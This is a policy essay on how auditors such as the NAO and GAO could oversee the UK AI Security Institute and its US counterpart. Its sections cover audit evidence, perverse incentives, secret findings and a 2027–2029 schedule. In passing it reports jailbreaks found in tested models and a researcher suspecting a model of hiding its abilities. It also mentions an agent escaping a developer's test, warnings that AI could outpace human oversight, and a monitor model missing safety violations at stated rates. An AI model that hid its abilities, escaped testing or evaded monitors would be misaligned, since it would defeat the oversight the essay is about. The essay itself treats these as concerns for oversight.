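The rise in GAO's own rate, from 70% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, doesn't show whether agencies have become more willing to act. Both figures describe recommendations that GAO made in 2020, because GAO lengthened the waiting time from four years to five between the two. The increase is the additional share of those recommendations that agencies finished in the extra year. GAO had a sensible reason for the change, since agencies often keep working on recommendations into the fifth year.

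Even a perfectly comparable rate would measure the wrong thing for most purposes. In 2024 the NAO criticised the Home Office for buying a site called Northeye to house asylum seekers. Officials had skipped some of the usual checks, and contamination made the site unsuitable. The Home Office says it now expects every such purchase to go through set stages, with a business case and formal approval. This is a real change in procedure, but it doesn't show whether the Home Office buys better sites. The extra approvals might make it too slow to buy a good one.

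The same could happen at AISI. An auditor might recommend that it keep a register of every weakness it reports to developers. AISI could set one up in a week, and the auditor's implementation rate would rise even if no developer had fixed any of the weaknesses. An auditor could also raise the rate by recommending only what officials already planned to do.

### What audited officials report

Independent researchers have mostly studied the influence of performance audits by surveying people whose organisations were audited. In *Supreme Audit Institutions in a High-impact Context*, Johnsen, Reichborn-Kjennerud and colleagues (2019) surveyed civil servants in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden who had handled a performance audit for their organisation. Of the 1,202 people they approached, 643 (53%) replied, but only 167 (14%) gave answers complete enough for every part of the analysis.

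The civil servants scored each effect from 1 ("to a very little extent") to 5 ("to a very large extent"):

| Effect of the audit | Average score |
|---|---|
| It was useful | 3.28 |
| The organisation made changes because of it | 3.22 |
| It prompted improvements | 3.08 |
| Someone used it to hold the ministry and agencies to account | 2.69 |

Johnsen and colleagues conclude that performance audits have positive effects. This is a fairly generous reading of scores so close to the middle of the scale, especially as the researchers chose countries where earlier research suggested that audits work well. However, the people giving the scores may have been reluctant to give high marks because auditors had often criticised their organisations.

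Johnsen and colleagues report that researchers elsewhere have found similar or smaller effects. Morin found a modest impact in Canada. Van Loocke and Put reviewed 14 studies from 1980 to 2008, then repeated Morin's research design in a Dutch case and again found that audits had an effect, though possibly a modest one. They also advised researchers to look beyond savings and implementation rates, because the share of recommendations carried out is a poor measure of how much an audit achieved compared with what it could have. Raudla and colleagues found that Estonian officials considered audits useful, although the audits led to few changes and rarely helped anyone hold a minister to account. Reichborn-Kjennerud found a larger impact in Norway.

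The conditions associated with an audit's influence vary by country. Media pressure mattered in Norway and Estonia but apparently not in Canada. Officials were more likely to make changes they had already planned in Norway, but not in Estonia. Torres, Yetano and Pina compared several national systems and found more influence where officials acted on recommendations, auditors followed up and parliament discussed the audit. This finding is partly circular, because acting on a recommendation is itself a form of influence.

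Across the four Nordic countries, officials who thought the audit report was good were more likely to find the audit useful and to report changes, and report quality was one of the better predictors. Officials also found audits more useful when the auditors were less rigid and when they regarded the audit office as legitimate. But Johnsen and colleagues measured legitimacy partly by asking whether the office contributes to improvement, so a correlation with reported improvement is to be expected. They acknowledge that cause and effect may run the other way. The data supported four of their 13 hypotheses.

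Two weaker findings are relevant to an audit of AISI. Officials who found the audit stressful reported slightly more change, so an audit that officials find comfortable is not necessarily effective. Officials also reported less change after audits of results than after audits of compliance with rules. Perhaps they know exactly what to fix when they have broken a rule, but have to work out what to do about a disappointing result. An auditor who asks whether AISI reduced risk may therefore see less change than one who asks whether it kept its files in order, even though the first question matters more.

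These surveys cover only audited organisations, so they cannot show what would have changed without an audit. Blume and Voigt compared whole countries instead and found no significant link between how a country organises its audit office and its fiscal policy, government effectiveness or productivity, although people perceived more corruption where the audit office was a court. They could not compare countries with and without an audit office, because almost every country has one. The case studies that Rana and colleagues reviewed do not fill this gap either, because they are better at explaining how one audit led to a change than at showing how often audits do.

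### Management, policy and public debate

The clearest examples are changes in how organisations are managed, particularly where one organisation controls both the problem and the solution. In 2021 GAO reported that the Small Business Administration had weak protection against fraud in its COVID-19 loans, and recommended a plan to oversee them. The agency added automatic screening and checked applications against tax records. GAO estimated that the agency saved $16.6 billion by rejecting ineligible or fraudulent applications.

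An auditor could change AISI's own management in much the same way. But private companies carry out the repairs that make a model safer. Getting from audit to outcome therefore takes at least one more step than it did at the loan agency, and neither the auditor nor AISI controls that step.

Changes in policy are harder to credit to an audit because other people usually want them too. In May 2024 GAO reported that the US Navy had started building the first of a new class of warship before finishing the design, which had caused long delays. In July it gave congressional staff a fact sheet assessing the plan to buy a seventh ship. The following March, Congress provided about $1 billion less than the Navy programme had requested, equal to the cost of one ship. The match between GAO's advice and the decision is persuasive evidence of its influence, though members of Congress could have seen for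 themselves that the ships were late. The claim that in the 2026 defence act Congress approved more than 60 directives "consistent with" GAO's work is much weaker evidence, because Congress could have reached the same views independently.

The closest British example to AISI's work is the NAO's 2025 report on cyber resilience. The NAO says the report informed the government's Cyber Action Plan of January 2026, which commits the government to reporting twice a year on progress with the NAO's recommendations. This is good evidence that the report influenced the plan, but it does not yet show that departments are harder to hack.

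Audit offices can easily count how often they feature in public debate, but the value of that debate is hard to judge. The NAO supported 57 evidence sessions of the Committee of Public Accounts in 2025–26 and got 7,034 media mentions, short of its target of 8,000. GAO's senior staff testified to Congress 46 times in 2025 against a target of 90, partly because committees held fewer hearings, which is unrelated to the quality of its audits.

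Media coverage alone may not achieve much. In the Nordic study, the amount of media interest did not predict whether anyone used an audit to hold a ministry to account. Coverage mattered when it had consequences, such as a political debate or pressure on the minister from opponents. An audit of AISI would probably need an MP willing to keep asking about it, especially about matters that AISI's staff cannot settle themselves, such as the lack of a stated aim from ministers.

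An audit can also help people inside an organisation who already know about a problem. Brown and Craft studied audits in American states in 1980 and concluded that auditors seldom surprised anyone with new information. They confirmed what officials suspected, or documented what officials knew but could not prove. Some of AISI's staff may already know that nobody tracks whether developers' repairs last. A published finding would give them a much stronger case for more staff to do that work.

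### Experiments on audits of spending

Studies that assigned audits at random provide much stronger evidence of cause. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports one such study in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects, but a randomly chosen group of villages learned in advance that theirs would certainly be audited. Engineers later sampled the finished roads to estimate what each should have cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. The certainty of an audit reduced the share of claimed spending that was unaccounted for by about eight percentage points.

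This is an impressive result, but most of the money that would have gone missing without audits still did. Officials in villages that expected an audit also adapted by giving more of the paid work to relatives of the people running the project, which is harder for an auditor to object to than a false invoice.

In Brazil, the federal government used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with others that had not. A past audit reduced later corruption by about 8% and made legal action about 20% more likely. The 8% is a share of the corruption that would otherwise have occurred, so the effect is smaller than Olken's eight percentage points of all spending. The paper attributes most of the reduction to local politicians expecting greater penalties for corruption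 beyond losing elections, such as prosecution.

These experiments show more firmly than any survey of officials could that audits can change behaviour. The findings apply best to AISI's spending, such as its grants to outside researchers, and much less well to its testing. Fear of an audit can deter someone from stealing from a road project because he knows he is doing wrong, but it won't show an AISI researcher that a test misses a dangerous ability. The Indonesian engineers could also dig into a road to find out what had happened, whereas nobody can examine an AI incident that never took place.

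The effect of expecting an audit may be the most useful part of performance auditing to apply to AI safety institutes. The NAO could announce that in 2028 it will examine AISI's files on a random sample of the models released in 2027. Staff would then have a reason to keep good records on all of that year's models, because they could not know which ones would be sampled. This would cost very little until the auditors arrived, but it would not address problems that leave no trace in the files.

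### Checks that become rituals

The best-known critique of auditing is *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power. He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit, with more procedures, records and sign-offs. In some organisations this paperwork stays separate from the real work and changes nothing, while in others the auditor's priorities take over the real work. In both cases, the audit reassures the public in a way the facts may not justify.

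AISI staff could, for example, complete a risk assessment before every cyber test because an auditor will ask for it. If they copied the assessment from the previous test and changed the date, it would complete the file without making the test safer. An auditor who checked only that the form existed would make matters slightly worse, because ministers would then believe that someone had thought about the risk.

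The evidence does not support Power's argument as an account of auditing in general, though the danger he describes is real. Audits reduced the amount of money that went missing in Indonesia and reduced corruption in Brazil, which would be unlikely if they were only rituals. The Nordic officials found rigid audits less useful, which fits his argument, but on average they still reported some change.

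A study from Chile shows that audits can make public purchasing worse. Chilean law prefers public bodies to buy through open auctions, because these are more competitive and transparent than contracts awarded directly to a supplier. The national audit office used a scoring rule to choose whom to audit, so Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz compared bodies just above the threshold with similar ones just below it. Their paper, *Distortion by Audit*, reports that the audited bodies then used fewer auctions and more direct contracts.

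The likely reason is that an auction has more steps, and an official can make a mistake at any of them that an auditor could find. Officials who had been through an audit therefore learned that auctions were risky for them. This could happen even if the auditors were honest and competent, as long as they checked each type of purchase thoroughly.

AISI could easily face the same incentive. A long simulated cyber attack has many more steps than a set of exam questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor makes 40 checks on the simulation and 10 on the exam, and that staff have a 5% chance of failing each check. The chance of at least one adverse finding is then 87% for the simulation and 40% for the exam. Staff who wanted a clean audit would set more exams, even though the simulation gives much better evidence of what an attacker could do.

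An auditor can reduce this problem by reporting the share of checks that staff failed, which would be about 5% for both tests, and by giving serious faults more weight than trivial ones. Asking why AISI chose each type of test would also help, because AISI would then have to justify choosing the easy option too.

### Counting models, choosing easy findings and writing less candidly

Any number that people care about can lead to goal displacement. At AISI, the most obvious one is how many models it has tested. A team with 24 weeks could spend eight weeks on each of three models, or two weeks on each of twelve. The second plan looks four times as productive, but it could miss anything that takes more than two weeks to find.

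The share of weaknesses that developers repair is a better measure, but staff could distort that as well. Suppose that in a typical year staff report 15 weaknesses that are easy to fix, of which developers repair 90%, and five difficult ones, of which developers repair 20%. The overall repair rate is about 73%. If staff stopped looking for the difficult ones, the rate would rise to 90%, even though developers would make one fewer repair, which might have mattered more than all the others. An auditor could guard against this by having specialists grade each weakness for seriousness and difficulty, and reporting the repair rate for each grade.

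Audits could also make AISI's staff more careful about what they write. A researcher might now email a developer: "We're only half sure, but we think the model is hiding how good it is at this." If the researcher expects an auditor to quote that email two years later, after the suspicion has proved wrong, they may be tempted to wait for proof or mention it only by phone. Waiting would delay the warning to the developer, and either choice would leave the auditor with less written evidence. Developers might also share less, since an auditor can see AISI's copy of anything they send.

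The size of this effect is hard to predict. Civil servants already know that their emails may become public, and they still write some very frank ones. But AISI depends on early, uncertain warnings more than most public bodies do. The auditor should judge a warning by what staff knew when they sent it, and should treat a reasonable false alarm as a sign that the system works, because an institute that never raised one would probably be waiting too long to give warnings.

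Officials' caution can extend beyond their emails. Johnsen and colleagues asked whether media attention had made the organisation too careful. They combined this with other consequences, such as political pressure, in a single score, and higher scores were associated with greater accountability. So the conditions that help MPs hold officials to account may also make officials avoid risks. After a critical audit of its July 2026 incident, for example, AISI might drop its most realistic cyber tests when better monitoring would have been enough.

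Performance targets can distort auditors' own work too. The NAO aims to publish 60 value-for-money reports a year and published 61 in 2025–26. GAO aims to include recommendations in at least 60% of its new products and managed 62% in 2025. The easiest way to meet such targets is to write shorter reports and add a weak recommendation to some of them. There is no evidence that either office does this, though auditors would raise the same risk with a body they were auditing. GAO also reports that 98% of its work for Congress arrived on time, but that figure comes from a survey with a response rate of about 2%.

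### Auditors' replies and the remedies they have tried

Auditors accept some of these criticisms. In March 2026 the head of the NAO signed a joint letter with the Chancellor and the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts, urging ministers and senior officials to consider the benefits of innovation and not only its risks. According to the NAO, the letter made clear that departments may be justified in taking more risk across a range of projects, provided they set limits and learn quickly when something fails. The letter is useful because an official who tries something new can later cite it. It would carry more weight if the next report on a failed experiment treated the official fairly. The joint signature is also slightly awkward, because the head of the NAO audits the Chancellor's own department.

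The NAO has also audited excessive caution directly. In 2025 it examined how UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, takes risks when it decides what to fund. The funder is now writing clearer guidance on how much risk it will accept and giving its decision-makers extra training. An auditor could similarly ask AISI how often it tries a new type of test that might not work, and what happens to the staff when such a test doesn't work.

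The NAO has recommended lighter controls and reporting requirements for small public bodies and is discussing them with the Treasury. This matters for AISI, which has a little over 100 technical staff. An audit that took up the equivalent of five of them for a year would use nearly 5% of its technical capacity. The auditors could take up less staff time by working from records AISI needs anyway, such as its test logs and its reports to developers, instead of asking for new ones.

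GAO responds to doubts about its benefit figures by arguing that it probably understates its influence, because its staff cannot always document a direct link between their work and a benefit. Its implementation rate also excludes partly completed recommendations. Both points are fair, but nobody knows the size of the missing benefits or the doubtful ones, so we can't assume they cancel out.

An auditor of AISI could test its own influence. Before publishing, it could record what AISI already planned to change and how AISI was doing on a few important measures, such as the share of serious weaknesses AISI had retested. It could then choose at random the order in which to examine AISI's teams, delay telling AISI which would go first, and compare the teams already audited with those still waiting. The comparison would be rough, because AISI is small and its teams would talk to each other. It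 would still be better evidence than asking AISI's managers a year later whether they had found the audit helpful.

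## Reporting, secrecy and follow-up

The NAO can't order AISI to do anything. If the NAO found that AISI had lost track of half the weaknesses it reported to developers, AISI could carry on as before. An audit report has most of its effect after publication, when elected politicians make officials answer it in public.

### The route through Parliament

In the UK those politicians are usually the members of the Committee of Public Accounts, known as the Public Accounts Committee. The committee examines many of the NAO's reports and questions the accounting officer rather than the minister, because the accounting officer is personally responsible for the spending. It then publishes its own report. The government replies in a Treasury minute, which states whether it agrees with each recommendation and when it expects to finish the work. The government usually has two months to reply to a select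 committee, as with the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

Suppose the NAO reports in March that AISI doesn't know what happened to 30 of 100 serious weaknesses, and in May MPs ask the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary why. The government could promise in the Treasury minute that from December AISI will retest every serious weakness within 90 days of the developer's repair. MPs could then call the permanent secretary back in January and ask how many retests were late. They would gain very little from a promise that AISI will "strengthen its monitoring".

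The National Audit Office keeps a public tracker of every recommendation in its reports since April 2019, because promises are easy to forget when ministers and officials change jobs. Anyone could look up a recommendation to AISI years later, though it is worth checking whether "implemented" is the auditor's judgement or the department's.

The Public Accounts Committee generally does not examine the merits of policy, so it is a poor place to argue about whether AISI needs legal powers. Other committees can do that without waiting for an audit. When the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister on 4 September 2026 about the Hugging Face break-in, she gave him two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish her letter and his reply. This is an easy way to get an answer, though the minister chooses what evidence to include.

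Ministers can also report to Parliament unprompted. In the written statement *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 7 September about the summer's incidents with AI agents, including AISI's own. AISI had published its account nearly five weeks earlier. MPs can question a witness on the spot at a hearing, but not a minister who makes a written statement.

### The route through Congress

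American law is stricter about how agencies reply to audits. The head of a federal agency has 180 days after a GAO recommendation to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done or plans to do. Agencies must also list recommendations that have been open for more than a year with their annual budget requests to Congress. GAO keeps its own public list of recommendations, decides when to close each one, and writes to the heads of major agencies about those it considers most urgent.

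For CAISI, the American institute, the reply would come from the Commerce Secretary. Congressional committees could hold hearings on it, and Congress could also withhold funding, as it did when it held back $25 million from the Transportation Security Administration. MPs have less financial leverage in practice, because the Commons rarely cuts a department's budget to make a point.

In both countries, the law can require a department to reply but cannot compel it to agree.

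### What to do with findings that cannot be published

Some of what an auditor found at AISI would have to stay secret. A working method for getting pathogen instructions out of a model could remain dangerous for years. A developer's launch date is commercially sensitive only until the launch. An email showing that AISI sent its findings late is merely embarrassing, so it should be published. The auditor should give a specific reason for each deletion, because a general label such as "sensitive" could be used to withhold all three.

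One option is for the auditor to publish the questions, criteria and conclusions, and put the dangerous evidence in a **closed annex** for readers with security clearance. Outsiders can then check whether the published reasoning makes sense, but not whether the evidence supports it. The auditor could improve on this slightly by also publishing a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone edited it. If the government later released the annex, readers could use the hash to confirm that it was the auditor's original document, but not that its contents were correct.

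A committee cleared to read secret material lets politicians see the full evidence. The UK already has the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses and several parties and see secret material about the intelligence agencies. The prime minister can keep material out of its published reports on security grounds. Outsiders have to take the members' word for what they read, but a unanimous report is more credible when the members had political reasons to disagree. The members would need technical help to judge a biology test, and ministers would probably have to extend the committee's remit before it could examine AISI.

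**Delayed publication** lets outsiders eventually check nearly everything, but the date is hard to choose. A jailbreak that a developer has blocked in one model may still work on the next, so waiting until the repair has passed a retest would be safer than waiting a fixed six months. If publication depended only on a successful retest, though, a developer could keep a weakness secret indefinitely by not repairing it. The rule therefore also needs a final date, after which AISI publishes at least the existence of the weakness. By the time AISI publishes, the developer may also have withdrawn the model, so outsiders could read the transcripts but not repeat the tests.

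AISI already publishes summary statistics, such as how long its testers took to find a universal jailbreak in an older model and in a newer one. Outsiders can compare these figures from year to year and check them for consistency, but they can't check the entries used to calculate them.

An auditor can check published figures against files that the public cannot see. For example, if AISI publishes figures based on 100 records, the auditor can pick 40 at random and compare them with the original files. If five of the 100 are wrong, the auditor has about a 93% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor finds no errors, the public has a good reason to trust the total.

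A published total can reveal one company's confidential figure if the other companies disclose theirs. If AISI reports 20 unrepaired weaknesses across four developers, and three of them announce that they have five, six and seven, readers can work out that the fourth has two. AISI could publish ranges instead of exact totals, or wait until it has enough cases to hide any one company's.

These arrangements work best together. AISI could publish statistics every year, let the auditor check a sample, and put the most sensitive details in an annex with a set release date. The published part could also give confidence grades like those in the NAO's report on the cyber security programme.

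### Whether openness would cost AISI its access

Developers could cooperate less if AISI publishes how many weaknesses they fix. If AISI announces that a company fixed only 40% of the serious weaknesses in its model, the company may give AISI three days with its next model instead of three weeks. AISI would then find fewer weaknesses, and publishing the figure would have made people less safe. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges in its November report that voluntary cooperation has made AISI's work possible, but does not guarantee that AISI will get access to models before release or that companies will disclose incidents.

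Companies care about what outsiders publish. At a hearing on 30 November, Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted "a lot of the evidence" an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. But there is little sign so far that openness drives developers away from AISI. It has reported jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, and it named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its account of the July incident. Its one known loss of access followed a White House request unrelated to these disclosures.

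The usual reply is that Parliament should make access compulsory, so that no company could punish AISI for being frank. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments were never meant to be permanent, and that relying on them indefinitely could produce a decade of promises with no enforceable accountability. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) is more favourable to the voluntary approach. It describes the commitment that the White House and several leading AI companies released in autumn 2026 as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, although one that leaves questions unanswered.

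A British access law would help, but its effect would be limited because most of the major developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could require them to share a model before selling it in the UK, but a company could respond by launching there late or not at all. Criminals elsewhere could still use the model, untested by AISI, to attack British hospitals.

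A law could make OpenAI hand over a model and report incidents, but it probably couldn't make the company meet AISI's staff every week or show them how its safety monitors reason. It makes sense for the law to require only access to the model, enough time to test it, and prompt reports of incidents, and to leave the rest to voluntary cooperation.

The worry about access is a much stronger argument against publishing certain details than against letting an auditor read the files. The NAO could, for example, examine every email between AISI and Anthropic and publish only one percentage.

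### Comparing the possible overseers

The table scores six possible overseers from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). The scores are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move most of them by a point.

| Overseer | Independence | Technical skill | Access | Power to compel a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme audit institution | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Inspector general (US only) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Legislative committee | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
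| Commissioned evaluation | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Scientific board | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Peer review by other institutes | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The NAO and GAO score well on independence because their heads are hard to dismiss. They lose a point on access because developers hold much of the best evidence. Inspectors general do better on access because American law lets them subpoena documents from private companies, although the president can dismiss them.

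A committee of MPs can summon witnesses and expects a reply from the government within two months. But it has a small staff, and ministers can resist its requests for internal papers. Party loyalty may also make some members too lenient with AISI and others too harsh.

The remaining three have the skill but little power. The Cabinet Office could hire excellent evaluators and then ignore them. Members of a scientific board might depend on AISI for grants or early access to its data. Other countries' institutes understand the work best, but many are AISI's partners, and an institute that expects AISI to review it next year has a reason to soften its criticism.

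Adding up each row would be misleading, because even an expert scientific board is easy to ignore if it has no power, and a powerful committee may demand the wrong thing if it misunderstands the tests. The NAO should probably lead, with outside scientists judging the tests and a committee of MPs insisting on a reply. Peer reviewers could help by rerunning some of AISI's tests on publicly available models, which would require no special access.

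### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689) on 18 November 2026. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The government's formal reply is due around 18 January 2027. By early December, the closest it had come to a response was the prime minister's remarks to MPs on 30 November and his office's announcement that day. He set out four principles: people stay in control of AI, developers are open about its risks, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves good ends.

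| Gap | The prime minister's position on 30 November |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | None given |
| Legal powers to get access to models | Asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's testing |
| Independent verification of safety claims | A principle, perhaps with experts embedded in the companies |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | A principle that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
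| Safety evidence before release | No specific requirement |
| Mandatory incident reporting | A principle that developers report incidents quickly |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | No specific power |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights | A principle that AI stays out of the hands of bad actors |
| Liability and redress | None given |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None given |

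Existing principles address about half the gaps, but no law addresses any of them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government has promised to pass, requires organisations to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours. It covers essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and managed IT providers. This requirement is useful, but it may not cover an agent escaping a developer's test, which is not necessarily an attack. The October amendment may give the government some power to inspect AI companies, depending on the detailed rules.

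The prime minister's silence on whistleblowers doesn't mean he has rejected protection for them, because he was speaking about international principles and not answering the committee point by point. The government had been noncommittal all autumn. In a letter to the committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". After a hearing three weeks later, Byrne complained that officials had admitted the government still hadn't decided how or when to act.

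The committee suggests that the UK may need five approaches together: targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. An auditor would have trouble crediting any later improvement to just one of them, or to AISI.

Nearly all of the ten gaps concern developers, and none is about checking AISI. This is a reasonable priority for MPs, but closing two of the gaps would make a large difference to an audit. A legal right of access to models would create dated records of requests and refusals, which an auditor could count. Mandatory incident reporting would give the auditor a list of failures from a source other than AISI.

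The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee commits in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) to tracking its recommendations and returning to unanswered questions. It took evidence from AISI in October, the same day it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four large developers, so it is well placed to take up a later audit.

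### AISI's letter to the prime minister

The four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent on 29 November was a secret warning that became public because the prime minister chose to release it. To his credit, he read from it at the hearing the next day and had asked AISI to publish it that afternoon. A prime minister who disliked such a letter could withhold it, whereas the head of the NAO can publish a value-for-money report without any minister's permission.

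According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), AISI's directors wrote that there are no known methods for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also warned that AI systems could take over more of the work of developing highly capable AI while people become less able to monitor those systems. They concluded that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

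Publishing the letter lets people check reports about it against the text. A Reuters story in The Straits Times attributes to AISI the statement that AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript that Byrne published, the prime minister says those words after he finishes quoting the passage, and they appear to be his own. The passage was more cautious and described how far this would go as "highly uncertain".

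An auditor would ask what evidence AISI had for the warning. Faisal gives two figures for how much research AI already does. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The companies' figures may well be right, but an auditor should check whether AISI had seen any of the records behind them or just repeated the figures.

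The conclusion would also be hard to score later. It is a warning about what "could" happen, with no date or probability, so almost anything that happened by 2029 would be consistent with it. Such vagueness is normal in a letter to a prime minister, and the warning was still worth sending. But AISI could keep a more precise version in a closed annex, such as "a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 our staff can no longer tell whether a leading model is hiding its abilities". After a few dozen such forecasts, an auditor could check whether events AISI gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time.

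### American bills on the institute

A Commerce Secretary set up CAISI, so a later one could close it or give it a different job. Representative Jay Obernolte is sponsoring a bill to establish the center in law and estimates that it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The director of the White House science office told lawmakers in January that the center would benefit from more resources. Senators have renewed a bipartisan bill on AI standards that would create a testbed programme and prize competitions.

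A law would help an auditor by stating the institute's purpose. FedScoop's summaries, though, mention money and new programmes but no duty to publish what happened to the weaknesses CAISSI reports or to undergo regular review. Congress often writes GAO reviews into laws, so it could easily add a short clause requiring GAO to report every three years on whether developers had repaired the weaknesses CAISSI found.

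Another bill would put duties on developers instead. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, all frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Larger ones would also undergo an annual independent compliance audit and publish quarterly assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The very largest would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

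Those reports could help someone auditing CAISSI. If a verifier found a serious weakness in a model that CAISSI had passed, the auditor would have a real missed case to investigate, which is better than a planted one. But the Commerce Department would be licensing the people whose findings could embarrass its own institute, so GAO should check how the department awards and withdraws licences.

None of this is close to certain. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) describes Congress and the president as far from agreement on what government should do. She wants a bipartisan commission like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001, and she wants some steps taken immediately, including embedded independent reviewers. GAO doesn't need to wait for any of this, because a congressional committee could ask it to examine CAISI now.

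### A schedule for 2027 to 2029

AISI has existed long enough to be audited, but it probably hasn't kept the right records. Auditors doing a full audit in 2027 might spend most of their time establishing that nobody had kept the lists they needed. Waiting until 2032 would be worse, because the government's published plans for AISI's budget end in March 2030 and ministers will have to decide what to do next. Publishing an audit in the summer of 2029 would leave time for a hearing and a formal reply before March 2030.

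| When | What happens | Who does it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | Ministers write down what AISI should achieve, and AISI starts a register of serious weaknesses | Cabinet Office and AISI | The aim, and the headings of the register |
| April to December 2027 | Baseline study of AISI's access, testing and repairs | Outside evaluators | A short report that includes what they could not find out |
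| March 2028 | First annual counts, for 2027 | AISI | Weaknesses reported, confirmed, repaired and retested |
| October 2028 to July 2029 | Full audit | NAO, with outside specialists | A report, with a closed annex if necessary |
| March 2029 | Second annual counts, for 2028 | AISI, with the NAO checking a sample | The same counts, with any corrections to the first year's |
| September to December 2029 | Hearing and formal reply | Public Accounts Committee and the government | Evidence, recommendations and target dates |

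The NAO should not help design the register and the baseline, since it will have to judge them later. Nobody can order it to do the audit. The Public Accounts Committee can propose one, but the Comptroller and Auditor General decides. If he declined, the Cabinet Office could commission an evaluation, and MPs should then insist on seeing the contract and the evaluators' original draft.

The baseline is hard to reconstruct afterwards, because developers withdraw models and staff leave. The evaluators should therefore save the evidence as well as summarising it: test logs, the model version, the dates of each request and delivery, and AISI's own view at the time of how good its tests were. The Prime Minister's Office describes another £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The evaluators should also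 work out how much of that reaches AISI, because without that figure an auditor in 2029 couldn't say what AISI's results had cost.

The annual counts can be misleading, because repairs often happen in a later year than the reports that prompted them. Suppose AISI reports 100 weaknesses in 2027 and developers repair 50 of them by December. In 2028 AISI reports 200, and developers repair 100 of those plus 20 left over from 2027. Developers repaired half of the new weaknesses by the end of each year, but dividing each year's repairs by that year's reports gives 50% and then 60%, which makes the repair rate appear to improve. AISI should track each year's weaknesses separately until it has closed them all.

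It should also publish how often its reviewers miss things. Faisal reports that when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra as a reviewer, the model missed known safety violations in 19% of transcripts, and in 51% when it could read the chain of thought. If a reviewer like that found violations in 81 transcripts, the true number would be about 100 at the lower miss rate and about 165 at the higher one. Changing the reviewer could therefore raise the count by about 65%, or lower it by about 40%, even if the models behaved the same.

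The NAO need not wait until 2029 if something goes badly wrong. A second incident like the one in July 2026, or another loss of access, could justify a short factual report within a few months.

The register should come first, even if the rest of the schedule slips, because every later count and audit would depend on it. AISI could start it in January with a spreadsheet.
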